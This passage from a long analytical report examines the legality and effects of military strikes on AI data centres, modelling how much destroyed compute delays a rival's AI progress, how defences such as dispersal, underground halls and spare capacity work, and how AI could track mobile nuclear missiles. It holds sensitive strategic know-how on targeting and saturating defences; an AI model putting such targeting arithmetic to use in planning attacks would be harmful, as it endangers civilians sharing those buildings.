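Suppose that 5% of the servers in a commercial data centre sort drone footage for an army, and the rest process payments for banks. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague says that, on the dominant legal view, the whole building can become a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action. Sorting the footage would probably be enough. Kalpouzos's phrase would not cover this building, although he didn't say that a smaller military share protects it.

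The second part of the test depends on what the army can do after the strike. RUSI notes that cloud work can move between regions more or less seamlessly, but an attacker seldom knows in advance how long a strike will interrupt it. The attacker gains very little if the footage sorting restarts elsewhere in ten minutes, but gains a real advantage if it stops for two days in the middle of an offensive.

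Proportionality is harder to judge. Deaths among the staff and damage to civilian property both count, though some lawyers would leave out the building itself once it is a military objective. The treaty doesn't mention outages. A few hours without card payments does not in itself kill or injure anyone or damage an object, but losing a hospital's records could kill people. RUSI counts outages and lost data as civilian harm. It argues that even if the Gulf sites had held American or Israeli military work, the advantage would not necessarily have justified that harm.

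Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought it was not. The question is important for Bahrain, which has moved about 85% of its government data to AWS since 2019, according to company statements cited by DefenseScoop. If data is not an object, the permanent loss of a country's records counts on the civilian side of the calculation only through the harm to people that follows.

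Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, in an article that The Intercept quotes, add that an attacker must hit only the part of the building with the military servers if it can. In the example, this could spare most of the banks' servers. But the attacker would need to know which hall the army uses, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that even cloud providers can't always tell what a given data centre supports.

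None of the attackers of 2026 has published enough to show that its attacks pass these tests. Iran needed good reason to believe that the Amazon sites were serving its enemies' forces, and an attack "to identify the role" of the sites would be close to an admission that it had no such reason. Its list of 18 companies does not provide one either, because the law applies to a particular building at a particular time. Russia's claims about De Novo and Ukrsibbank would satisfy the first part of the test if they were true.

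Zelensky cited Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres, but these can't by themselves justify attacks on Yandex, because Article 52(1) of the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that the sites contributed to Russian military action. At Sasovo it could instead argue that it was aiming at the machine-tool plant and that the damage to the data centre was incidental. The unfinished Sberbank site could count as a military objective because of its "purpose", which lawyers take to mean intended future use, but only if Russia meant to use it for military work.

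The Intercept asked Kalpouzos about an Amazon data centre in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude, which American forces reportedly used in the war against Iran. He said that whether the site is a lawful target depends on what it is doing at the time of the attack. If it is still training the model for military operations, for instance by improving how it classifies objects, it could be a lawful target. If it finished that work months ago and now serves shoppers, the earlier training doesn't make it one.

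These rules give a government a questionable reason to hide military AI in commercial buildings. An enemy that respects the presumption of civilian use could not attack such a building without evidence of the military work inside. But if the enemy discovered that work, civilian servers could be destroyed along with the army's. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that choosing to share cloud infrastructure with civilians could itself raise legal concerns for a military, because sharing makes a strike more likely or increases the harm to civilians from one.

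## Estimating how much an attack would take away, and for how long

The attacks of 2026 hit a few buildings at a time. To cripple a rival's AI, a government would have to hit many more. Nobody has tried this, so estimates of the effect depend on arithmetic and models.

### The share that survives

A first estimate needs only two numbers: the share of a country's AI capacity that the attacker has located (L), and the share of the located capacity that the attack destroys (k).

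Surviving share = 1 − L × k

If an attacker locates 80% of computing capacity and destroys 90% of what it locates, the attack removes 72% of the total and 28% survives. The shares are measured by capacity rather than by number of buildings because sites differ so much in size.

Concealment lowers L, the share of computing the attacker has located, and hardening lowers k, the share of located computing it can destroy. An attacker that has located 80% of its target's computing can destroy at most 80%, however good its missiles are. Epoch AI estimates that it has found 46% of the world's AI computing. If an attacker had located the same share of its target's computing and destroyed 90% of that, 59% of the total would survive.

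The attacker can't be sure of L without knowing the rival's total compute, including the part it hasn't found. Suppose its target list adds up to 800,000 H100-equivalents, it believes the rival has a million, and the attack destroys 720,000. The attacker would expect 280,000 to survive. If the rival actually has 1.6 million, 880,000 survive, more than three times as many, and the attacker may not find out for months.

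The value of k also depends on when someone measures it. A data centre that loses power for two days counts as destroyed on the first day and as intact on the third.

### Why growth makes up for losses

Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing and plans to add 130 over the next year. An attack destroys 90. If building continues as planned, the country is back to 100 in 90/130 of a year, or about eight months. The world's stock grew a little faster than this in the year to mid-2026, reaching 2.6 times its earlier size. At that rate, the country would add 160 units in a year and recover in under seven months.

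At that point the country still has 90 fewer than the 190 it would have had without the attack, but this gap matters less as the stock grows. The table continues the example for three years, with planned growth of 2.3 times a year, and compares losing installed chips with losing chip production.

| | After the attack | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 230 | 529 | 1,217 |
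| 90% of installed chips destroyed | 10 | 140 | 439 | 1,127 |
| 90% of new chip supply lost | 100 | 113 | 143 | 212 |
| Both | 10 | 23 | 53 | 122 |
| Both, and 90% of the remaining new chips destroyed | 10 | 11 | 14 | 21 |

A country that loses its installed chips reaches 230 less than four months late and 529 less than two months late. If it loses its chip supply instead, it reaches 230 about two years late.

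The eight-month estimate holds only if building continues. The 130 would go into sites already under construction, with chips already on order. Replacing a destroyed site would take far longer than eight months, and an attacker could hit the construction sites too. If the country had to grow again from its remaining 10, at the same 2.3 times a year, it would need 2.8 years to get back to 100. The same attack could therefore set the country back eight months or nearly three years, depending on whether chip makers and builders keep delivering.

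### A model of strikes on American and Chinese computing

The most detailed public estimate is a quantitative model from a longer paper, summarized in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It estimates how long attacks on computing alone would delay a country trying to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If new software needs half as many operations for the same result, the same chips supply twice the effective compute. The calculation has four steps:

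1. Choose a milestone, such as ASI, and assume how much effective compute a developer needs to reach it.
2. Forecast how many chips the United States and China will have, and how they are divided among sites. The world total comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean and the distribution from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14% of the world's computing and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the author assumes that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and renting abroad.
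3. Use the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to work out how quickly those chips lead to better software.
4. Remove some of the chips and calculate how much later the country reaches the milestone.

The author varies the share of computing destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the chip industry, whether the strikes continue, and whether the defender gives its surviving chips to one developer.

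The minimal scenario has two versions. In the first, the attacker destroys between 50% and 90% of today's computing, mostly by hitting the largest data centres. This delays ASI very little, for the reason in the example above. In the second, the attacker destroys the leading chip factories, and the longest delay is nearly ten times as long. The medium scenario combines the two attacks. Its longest delay is barely longer than that from destroying the factories alone, but the attack remains effective later in the race, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones.

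In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys the chip factories and 90% of the installed computing, then 90% of whatever comes online each month. This works much better, since few new chips are made and most of those are soon destroyed, but it means bombing another great power indefinitely.

The author estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before ASI, no scenario gives a delay of more than three years. A reader comment under a related analysis, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, apparently by the same author, gives a wider range for an attack that cuts the leading developer's present and future computing by 90% and also hits the chip supply chain. The delay is about 7.5 years if the attack happens early and six months if it happens just before training ends. The timing of an attack may therefore matter more than its size.

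The author conservatively estimates that the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, counting both data centres and the chip industry, and a single target may contain several halls. The delay estimates take the percentage destroyed as given and don't consider how hard it is to destroy that much. A 90% loss means that L × k equals 0.9, which an attacker who has located only 80% of the capacity can't achieve. A defender could therefore rule out the heaviest strikes in the model by hiding a fifth of its capacity.

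The author considers such an attack enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China. China would have more targets to hit and less ability to strike far from home. It would also destroy the source of the Nvidia chips it imports and smuggles.

### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

A country's AI computing is normally divided among rival companies, and each company uses part of its share to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take most of the surviving chips and give them to the leading developer. In the model, that developer gets 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of any added later, and uses them all for research and training.

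Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developer has 25 of a country's 100 units of computing. The model assumes that customers use 37% of such a company's computing at first, which leaves about 16 units for research and training.

- If an attack destroys half the stock, 50 survives and the developer gets 45, nearly three times what it used for research before.
- If an attack destroys 90%, 10 survives and the developer gets 9, a little over half of what it had. Without the transfer it would have fewer than 2.
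- If an attacker cuts off new chips but leaves the data centres alone, the developer gets 90 immediately. On the figures in the table, the planned path without an attack or a transfer would take about three years to catch up.

According to the analysis behind the strike model, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI could therefore speed up the leading American project. A government could also pool its chips without being attacked, but an attack would make this politically easier.

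A government can get this benefit only once. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will centralise its computing anyway, in clusters of at least 100,000 chips, so that at least one Chinese developer can stay close to the American ones. If China has already done so before an attack, it will have fewer idle or civilian chips left to reassign.

The transfer also takes longer in practice than in a model. Companies use different chips and software, and the surviving chips would be at scattered sites, where training a single large AI model is difficult.

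### Chip factories as targets

The strike model's author says there are ten or fewer leading chip factories and advanced packaging plants, and thinks that losing them would remove more than 90% of new AI computing for years. Data centres are far more numerous, and a country can keep building them as long as it has chips to put in them.

But an attack on the factories does nothing to chips already in use. It works best years before a rival reaches a dangerous level of AI, when the attacker has the least evidence that such a drastic step is necessary. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival may already have installed the chips it needs.

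*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a partly redacted report by the company Gladstone AI, points out that Taiwan does most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips. Attacking these factories would mean attacking Taiwan, which may not be a party to the dispute. It would also cut off the supply of chips for phones, cars and weapons around the world, including the attacker's own.

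Chip production can fall even if no one attacks a chip factory. Qatar produces more than 38% of the world's helium, which chip makers use for cooling, and a commentary in Small Wars Journal reports that the war with Iran left Qatar unable to export it in liquid form. Other producers and stocks can make up part of the loss for a while, so chip production would probably fall by much less than 38%.

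### Whether money and builders would keep coming

The strike model assumes that the defender keeps racing during the attack and spends whatever is needed to stay on its original schedule. The author admits that private investors and insurers would probably be reluctant to pay for new targets, so the government might have to.

PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts the average cost of building a data center at $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, up from $7.7 million in 2020. A 100-megawatt site therefore costs more than $1 billion, excluding chips. Including chips and other equipment, it would cost $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt. The building is the smaller part of that total, so an owner whose halls burned down but whose chips survived would still have most of its investment.

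Growth may also slow without any attack. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* extrapolates from the observation that larger projects take longer to plan and build, adding a year of delay for each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of computing. In the example, growing tenfold would then take about 3.8 years instead of 2.8. Annual growth would drop from 2.3 times to about 1.8, and replacing the lost 90 would take about 13 months instead of eight. A whole country may behave differently, because the calculation concerns a single developer, which could keep increasing its training runs for another year or two by moving chips from other work.

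A rival can also slow construction without bombing. *AI Sovereignty*, a June 2026 paper on AI as an instrument of national power, warns that information operations could amplify local anger at data centres and the electricity and water projects they need. If such a campaign delayed enough new sites, it would reduce the yearly additions that the recovery depends on. Its effect would be hard to distinguish from that of ordinary opposition.

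### How much software progress depends on chips

Better software reduces the number of chips a country needs, so it offsets part of the loss from an attack. But researchers need chips to test new ideas, so an attack also slows software progress.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the combined effect. If a developer permanently lost 90% of its research computing, progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Progress would be about five times slower if the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding.

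Progress drops to a tenth immediately after the cut, because the developer can do only a tenth as much training. It then partly recovers, as improved software gets more out of each remaining chip. The size of the recovery depends on two numbers. The first, ε, measures how much research relies on chips: a tenfold cut in computing divides research effort by 10^ε. The other, β, measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The long-run slowdown works out as:

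Slowdown = 10^((ε + β) ÷ (1 + β))

If improvements don't get harder, β is 0 and the slowdown is 10^ε, or about a factor of four when ε is 0.6. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches a factor of ten whatever the value of ε. Values of 0.56 for ε and 1 for β would give the median slowdown of six. The analysis treats all AI development as one continuous training run, so a developer that had to start a new model from scratch would lose more time than it estimates.

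The sixfold slowdown lasts only until the chips are replaced. If a country rebuilt its stock in eight months, the whole project would take far less than six times as long.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a simpler check, a rule of thumb that ten times as much computing gives a lead of one to two years. The growth rates in this example fit that rule fairly well. If chips grow 2.3-fold and software becomes three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 6.9-fold a year and takes about 14 months to increase tenfold. A tenfold increase would take longer after an attack, since the software would improve more slowly too.

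Researchers disagree about how much a loss of chips would slow AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the time horizon, the testing organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In their theory, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing, so if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. If so, better software gives much less protection against a shortage of chips. They tested part of the theory on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training computation as predicted within each family. That supports the link between computation and ability, but it doesn't show what would happen to software research after a sudden loss of chips.

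The strike model and the sixfold estimate both use the AI Futures Project's account of software progress, so their agreement is weak evidence. If that account overstates software progress, both underestimate the damage.

### Sabotage by computer and slow repairs

The strike model counts only chips and chip production. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS, lists cyberattacks and strikes on energy infrastructure among the ways a state might stop a rival's project. Such attacks can stop chips from working without destroying them. Delaney also mentored the strike model's author.

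A cyberattack can be cheaper and less provocative than a missile, but is hard to repeat. Once the defender learns how the attacker got in, it can close that route and disconnect its most important computers from outside networks. The strike model's author expects that a few prominent incidents would lead the large companies to do this. A single outage would then delay development by days or weeks, unless it also damaged equipment or the developer had no clean copy of its work.

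Covert sabotage could last longer because the victim might mistake it for an ordinary fault. Harris and Harris describe a hypothetical scenario in which China steals what it needs from an American developer close to superintelligence, then deniably sabotages the developer's work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, many of them anonymous, during a year-long investigation, but they are also arguing for a secure national project.

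Their evidence on supplies is easier to check. American data centres rely on key components made in China, many of which an adversary could compromise. Harris and Harris expect that moving this production to the United States would take years, and warn that essential infrastructure also has lead times of years. Manufacturers often build large transformers to order, for example. A site with undamaged chips could therefore stay offline for a long time after losing its power equipment, and a country with plenty of new chips might have nowhere to run them. Spare parts and temporary generators would shorten the wait at some sites, but a large attack would leave many owners competing for the same spares.

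### If the attack starts a wider war

Strikes on several dozen sites in the United States or China would hit a nuclear power's home territory and could start a war, which the strike model leaves out. Such a war could disrupt shipping, electricity and chip production on both sides, making the delay longer than the model's figures. It could also shorten the delay by persuading the defending government to spend far more on military AI than it had planned.

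The American response is particularly hard to predict. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls the lack of a clear strategy for deterring attacks on AI a significant gap, and proposes that the government commit to specific responses such as economic sanctions. Sanctions might be a plausible response to stolen weights or a brief outage, but a president would probably consider much more after a missile strike on American soil.

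### Delay to development and loss in wartime

A delay of one to five years in reaching superintelligence hardly matters in a ten-day crisis. In ten days the country in the example adds fewer than 4 units to its stock, which replaces almost none of what it lost. Its armed forces have to run the models they already have on whatever computing still works.

The same attacks therefore rank very differently on the two clocks.

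| Attack | Effect during a ten-day crisis | Effect on later development |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day outage at sites with 80% of capacity | Only 20% available for half the crisis | About a week's delay |
| 90% of installed chips destroyed | 10% available at first, less than 14% at the end | Months if building continues, years if it doesn't |
| 90% of new chip supply lost | Almost none | Two years or more |

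The national surviving share can also mislead a defence ministry. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations have access to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents outside the rented foreign data centres. If 28% of that survived an attack, China would still have about 500,000, nearly three times what the 10,000 servers in the earlier example provide. But if the attacker knew about every building that held the army's own servers, L would be 100% for those servers, and with k at 90% only 1,000 of the 10,000 would survive.

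The army could take over civilian servers to replace those destroyed in an attack, but to do so within days it would need the model weights, compatible software and secure connections already in place. A government that had prepared none of this might have hundreds of thousands of working accelerators in the country and still be unable to use them before the crisis ended.

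## Protecting AI that cannot be hidden

A fleet of 10,000 AI servers draws more than 200 megawatts, so a rival will probably find it if the servers are at a few large sites. The owner can still reduce the share of servers that an attack would destroy, or arrange for the work to restart elsewhere. Which protections are worth paying for depends on the attack the owner expects, such as a few drones, weeks of missile strikes, or one person with a stolen pass.

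The data centre industry has prepared mainly for intruders. Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article on the Yandex strikes, tells Stokel-Walker that most data centre security standards are about restricting physical access. That threat is getting more attention. The FBI has stepped up its contacts with data centre owners, and some sites now have robot guard dogs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

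### Nets, jammers and interceptors

The cheapest measures protect the equipment outside the building from small drones. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets that block the view from above. Owners can add radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones, but aviation law severely limits how they can respond, according to the institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026). They usually need official permission to jam a drone or shoot it down, and some new drones use no radio control signals that could be jammed.

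Russia has begun to require and recommend such defences. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a decree of late August lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it, including from drones. In October the digital ministry recommended measures including nets, jammers, camouflage and underground building. TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* quotes an investment director who thinks that protective structures, nets, sensors and spare connections add 5 to 10% to the cost of a site. He compares this with losing 87% of the site's value in an attack, but leaves out how likely an attack is. On his figures, the spending pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of such a loss by about 6 to 11 percentage points over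 the life of the site. The defences may well achieve that near Moscow, but probably not in eastern Siberia.

Shooting drones down is harder for a company to organise. A security consultant says in Vesti's *ЦОДы под прицелом* (2026) that Russia only recently let private firms buy air defence equipment, and that they have nobody trained to use it. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) reports that Impact Drones, a San Francisco start-up, has announced interceptor drones for data centres, but the announcement is not evidence that they work.

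Even a good air defence lets something through if the attacker sends enough. Suppose it has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others. The chance that it stops every drone is 59% if five come but only 0.5% if 50 come, in which case five hit the site on average. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that jamming and air defence are costly and may not reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. Stopping ballistic missiles requires much more expensive interceptors, which a government at war also wants for its cities and airfields.

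### Underground halls

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is considering nearly all of these measures. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi. After Iran's attacks, officials began to revise the plan, according to six anonymous sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first gigawatt, costing $30 billion, would stay where it is with some added protection, and the rest would probably be spread around the country. Officials are looking at interceptors, jammers, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Some halls might go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan, and G42, the company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

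Enough rock keeps out drones and most missiles, but it may not stop very heavy bombs, which few countries have. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped twelve 13.6-tonne bombs on Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, and early assessments disagreed about the damage. Oleksandr Olshansky is the president of MiroHost, the Ukrainian company that lost a data centre in September. He told Stokel-Walker that real protection might mean building deep underground, which he considers unrealistic.

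Some of the equipment has to stay outside in any case. If the cooling fails, even undamaged servers have to shut down within minutes. Martin's article lists this dependence of one system on another among the main weaknesses of data centres.

How long generators can replace the grid depends on the size of the site. Ten servers and their cooling use about 55 megawatt-hours in ten days, for which a diesel generator would burn roughly 15,000 litres of fuel, or half a road tanker. Ten thousand servers would need 15 million litres, or 500 tankers. A command staff's bunker can therefore run on stored fuel through a short war, but a large underground fleet of servers still depends on a power line or pipeline that an enemy can cut.

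### Data centres on military bases

In March 2026 the US Army conditionally chose two companies to build and run large data centres on its land. The investment firm Carlyle would use about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre operator CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for construction. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) gives fiscal year 2027 as the expected start at Fort Bliss and 2029 at Dugway.

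Each project would cost about $2 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*. That would buy about 53 megawatts at Epoch AI's average cost if it includes chips, or about 187 megawatts at PitchBook's average if it doesn't. The figure more likely excludes chips, because the executive order behind the programme is for projects of 100 megawatts or more, as CoStar reports.

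The Army's later invitation to developers at nine bases was part of a wider search for sites. In October 2025 the Air Force offered land on five bases for up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The Department of the Air Force has since taken steps towards data centres at three installations in Alaska, the U.S. Space Force reports.

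A base has fences, guards and vetted staff, which makes sabotage harder. The American military also has legal powers that private owners lack to act against drones over some of its sites. But being on a base may not protect AI from missiles, because an enemy may attack the base anyway. The first phase of the UAE campus is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has targeted in the war. The campus's location was not publicly known until April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map of the campus.

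### Spreading the work and paying for spares

After losing his data centre, Olshansky still thinks that two copies of anything are better than one well-protected copy. MiroHost's customers mostly stayed online because the company had roughly doubled its capacity beforehand. Doubling is what it takes to survive the loss of one of two equal sites. With more sites, the spare capacity gets cheaper:

Capacity to buy = capacity needed × number of sites ÷ (number of sites − sites lost)

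| Equal sites | To survive the loss of one | To survive the loss of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200% | Not possible |
| 3 | 150% | 300% |
| 5 | 125% | 167% |
| 10 | 111% | 125% |

A ministry that needs 10,000 working servers and expects to lose two sites out of ten has to buy 12,500. At the price used earlier for the fleet, the extra 2,500 would cost about $1.6 billion. The ministry also has to guess correctly how many sites it will lose, and Amazon's guess for the UAE was too low.

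Herzinger (2026), in *Gathering Clouds*, an article for War on the Rocks, argues that governments should rely on this approach more than on fortified national data centres. He breaks it down into three parts:

- Dispersion is spreading data and computing over different places and legal jurisdictions.
- Elasticity is the technical ability to move work to other machines when some fail.
- Optionality is avoiding dependence on any one supplier or set of rules.

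The Pentagon's slow change from Claude to other models is a good example of what happens when a military has no ready alternatives. Herzinger works for Microsoft and acknowledges that the company stands to gain if governments take his advice.

He also points out that the Pentagon follows these principles in its solicitation for the Unified Cloud Marketplace, a planned new way of buying cloud services. The solicitation requires suppliers to have data centres at least 400 miles apart on separate power grids. A signal takes about 3 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, so someone asking a model a question wouldn't notice the delay. The distance protects well against a regional blackout or a flood, but less well against long-range drones, which reached Yandex sites in three different regions within four days.

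Most evidence that computing work can be moved successfully comes from websites, payments and databases, which run on ordinary servers. A large AI model needs accelerators at the new site, and owners rarely leave such expensive chips idle. Even for ordinary work, many customers don't pay for a second region because it costs more and is technically complicated, according to Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox. A military could instead remove civilian users from shared accelerators in an emergency, but it would have to arrange this in advance.

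Russia now has a rule of this kind. Private data centres must set aside 10% of their capacity for the state and hand it over within 24 hours of an order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state*. Owners can use the reserve until then. Nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity is already occupied, so the reserve about equals the free capacity. If the state took it, businesses that had lost their own servers would have nothing left to rent. The rule also doesn't add accelerators to data centres that have none.

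### Copies in allied countries

Ukraine protected its government records by moving them abroad. By mid-2022, ministries, universities, companies and individuals had moved more than ten petabytes of data to the cloud (Kaluderovic 2026, *The coming compute war in Ukraine*). The hosting company MiroHost kept its reserve in NATO countries, so Russia could not bomb it without risking war with the alliance. That risk does not deter every attacker. Iran struck data centres in Gulf states even though those states host American forces.

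A copy abroad also has to be truly separate from the original. A fire in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million websites, and many customers lost their data permanently because their backups were in the same building, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Mint's *Decoded*, which summarises Martin's analysis, recommends keeping backups and spreading work over several locations, but notes that laws requiring data to stay inside a country limit this. Russia has strict rules of this kind, but TechRadar reports that its companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and that some have begun moving work there, according to two industry sources. The state has also considered using foreign data centres, subject to approval by its security service, the FSB.

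The host country can become a problem of its own. Brookings lists three risks besides physical attack:

- Spies or insiders may steal model weights or tamper with the systems.
- Local law may let the host government demand data or change how a site operates.
- The host may gain leverage in a dispute, because moving a large site elsewhere is expensive.

In a Modern War Institute analysis, Vogt and Kollars write that China could use diplomatic pressure during a conflict to have American firms shut out of Johor, Malaysia, where American and Chinese companies are both building data centres. It might also try to capture AI data centres in southern Taiwan intact. Having a server captured is worse than having it destroyed, because the enemy can copy the model weights on it.

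These risks matter less for training than for inference. Brookings notes that training can be done almost anywhere, while inference benefits from being near its users. A large country could therefore train its models at home, far from its enemies, and keep only running copies abroad, but small states like the UAE don't have this option.

### Smaller models near the user

Foreign data centres are safe from most missiles, but soldiers need a connection to reach them. Kaluderovic describes a fictional Ukrainian attack with 800 autonomous drones. After eighteen minutes, Russian jamming cuts their link to the cloud. The drones keep following their last instructions, but the Russian guns they were sent to destroy have already moved. To avoid this, an army needs some computing close to the front.

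The Pentagon's cloud solicitation asks for devices that keep working with a poor connection or none, and lose only the functions that need a live link. Such devices protect against cut cables, jamming and the destruction of distant data centres. But they also bring the computer within range of shorter-range weapons, and each one needs its own power and repairs. The models also have to be small enough to fit. Mint points out that computing at the edge of a network can't replace the large clusters that train advanced models.

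### The sea floor and orbit

Companies have also put data centres in places that are hard to reach. Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and raised it two years later. The container drew about 240 kilowatts, enough for 14 of Nvidia's B300 servers. Microsoft has since dropped the idea. In October 2025, builders finished the first phase of a larger underwater project off Shanghai, China. That phase has a capacity of 2.3 megawatts, and the plan is for 24. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 24 megawatts would run about 11,000 H100-equivalents.

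Seawater cools an undersea data centre without cooling towers, and a drone can't reach the sea floor. But the data centre still gets its power and connection through cables to the shore, and crews have to raise a container to repair it. Its position is also known if ships have to avoid it.

Orbital computing was smaller still in early 2026. China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* counts 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation in orbit, out of 2,800 approved. Their developers said at launch that the 12 together could perform 5 quadrillion operations a second, equivalent to one to three H100s, depending on how one counts operations. The American company Starcloud had one satellite with a single H100. Google planned two prototypes for 2027. SpaceX had applied to launch a million satellites, though China in Space suspects the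 application may have been partly meant to create excitement before the company's stock market listing.

The same article cites an estimate of $51 billion to put a gigawatt of computing in orbit, compared with $16 billion on Earth. The Earth figure is less than half of Epoch AI's average, probably because it leaves out the chips. A square metre of good solar panel in constant sunlight supplies about 400 watts, so the ministry's 10,000 servers would need about 0.4 square kilometres of panels, plus radiators to shed the heat.

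Nothing that large can hide in space. Radars and telescopes on the ground routinely follow objects as small as 10 centimetres in low orbit, and amateur observers track secret military satellites. Anyone who has measured a satellite's orbit can calculate its position days ahead, unless it uses fuel to move. China, the United States, India and Russia have each shot down one of their own satellites. A network of thousands of satellites could keep working after losing several, but it would still need ground stations, which are fixed and have outdoor antennas.

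For now, the more practical military use of AI in orbit is analyzing images on the satellites that take them. Three Chinese Jilin satellites scan their own images and flag items of interest, so they can send down the important parts first.

### Where the measures conflict

Dispersal weakens air defence. One set of radars and interceptors might cover the UAE's original campus, but a network of data centres across the country needs several, or some sites will be undefended.

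Spreading the computers across many small sites also takes more people. Keeping one guard post staffed day and night requires about five guards, so a single large site with ten posts needs 50, while 100 small sites with two posts each need 1,000. Every site also has its own technicians and network links, any of which could let in a spy or a saboteur. Trouble is therefore more frequent, but a saboteur at one small site can disable only a hundredth of the fleet. That is a good trade for running models, but a poor one for training across all the sites at once if losing one site interrupts the whole run.

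Defences can also reveal a site's importance, as when a satellite analyst sees an anti-aircraft battery beside an ordinary-looking warehouse. Russia's ministry recommends camouflage, but it also sorts data centres into strategic, economic and corporate sites, and a copy of that list would make it much easier for an enemy to choose targets.

The hardest conflict is between protecting military AI and protecting civilians. Spreading military work over 100 commercial buildings protects the work but exposes the other customers in all 100 to attack. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asks in *Clouds of war* whether states have to keep military and civilian data centres physically separate. Separation would spare the civilians, but it would also show the enemy which buildings to hit. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about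 where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in wartime. Russia's 10% reserve could change that risk suddenly. If the state used the reserve for military work, the shops and clinics renting the rest of a building might not know that the building had become a more likely target.

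## What hiding AI does to the incentive to strike first in a crisis

Nets, spare servers and hidden halls reduce the damage an attack would do, but a rival's decision to attack depends on what it thinks the AI is about to do to it. A government might consider starting a war if it thought another army's AI was close to finding all of its own nuclear missiles, though no government would start one to stop an AI from drafting supply requests.

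### What AI still needs computing for once a crisis begins

Bombing data centres in a crisis removes only the advantages that still depend on them. AI provides many military advantages earlier, during development, such as better sensors, cheaper satellites or knowledge of a flaw in a rival's software.

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained how AI could help to find them. The trucks appear in parades, so programmers can train an image recogniser on photographs of them. The program can then search satellite images that human analysts have no time to look at. Even an approximate location would help an attacker. In most public models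 of an attack on these trucks, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be with nuclear warheads, so an attacker who can narrow that area needs fewer warheads.

This search has to happen during the crisis, because the trucks keep moving, but it may need little computing. At a resolution of one metre, a million square kilometres is a trillion pixels. A typical image detector does roughly 200,000 operations per pixel, so one H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed would finish in about eight minutes. The ministry's ten B300 servers would need about three seconds. Collecting the images would take far longer. Checking doubtful cases and adding other intelligence would need more computing, but probably far less than a gigawatt campus provides. A rival that destroyed every large data centre could therefore still lose its trucks, because a few racks in a basement could find them.

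In peacetime both countries keep these trucks in garrison, where a surprise attack could hit them without tracking, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* The trucks leave garrison once their governments raise the alert. Live tracking is therefore most valuable in a crisis, which is also when the other side has the most reason to attack the computers that do it.

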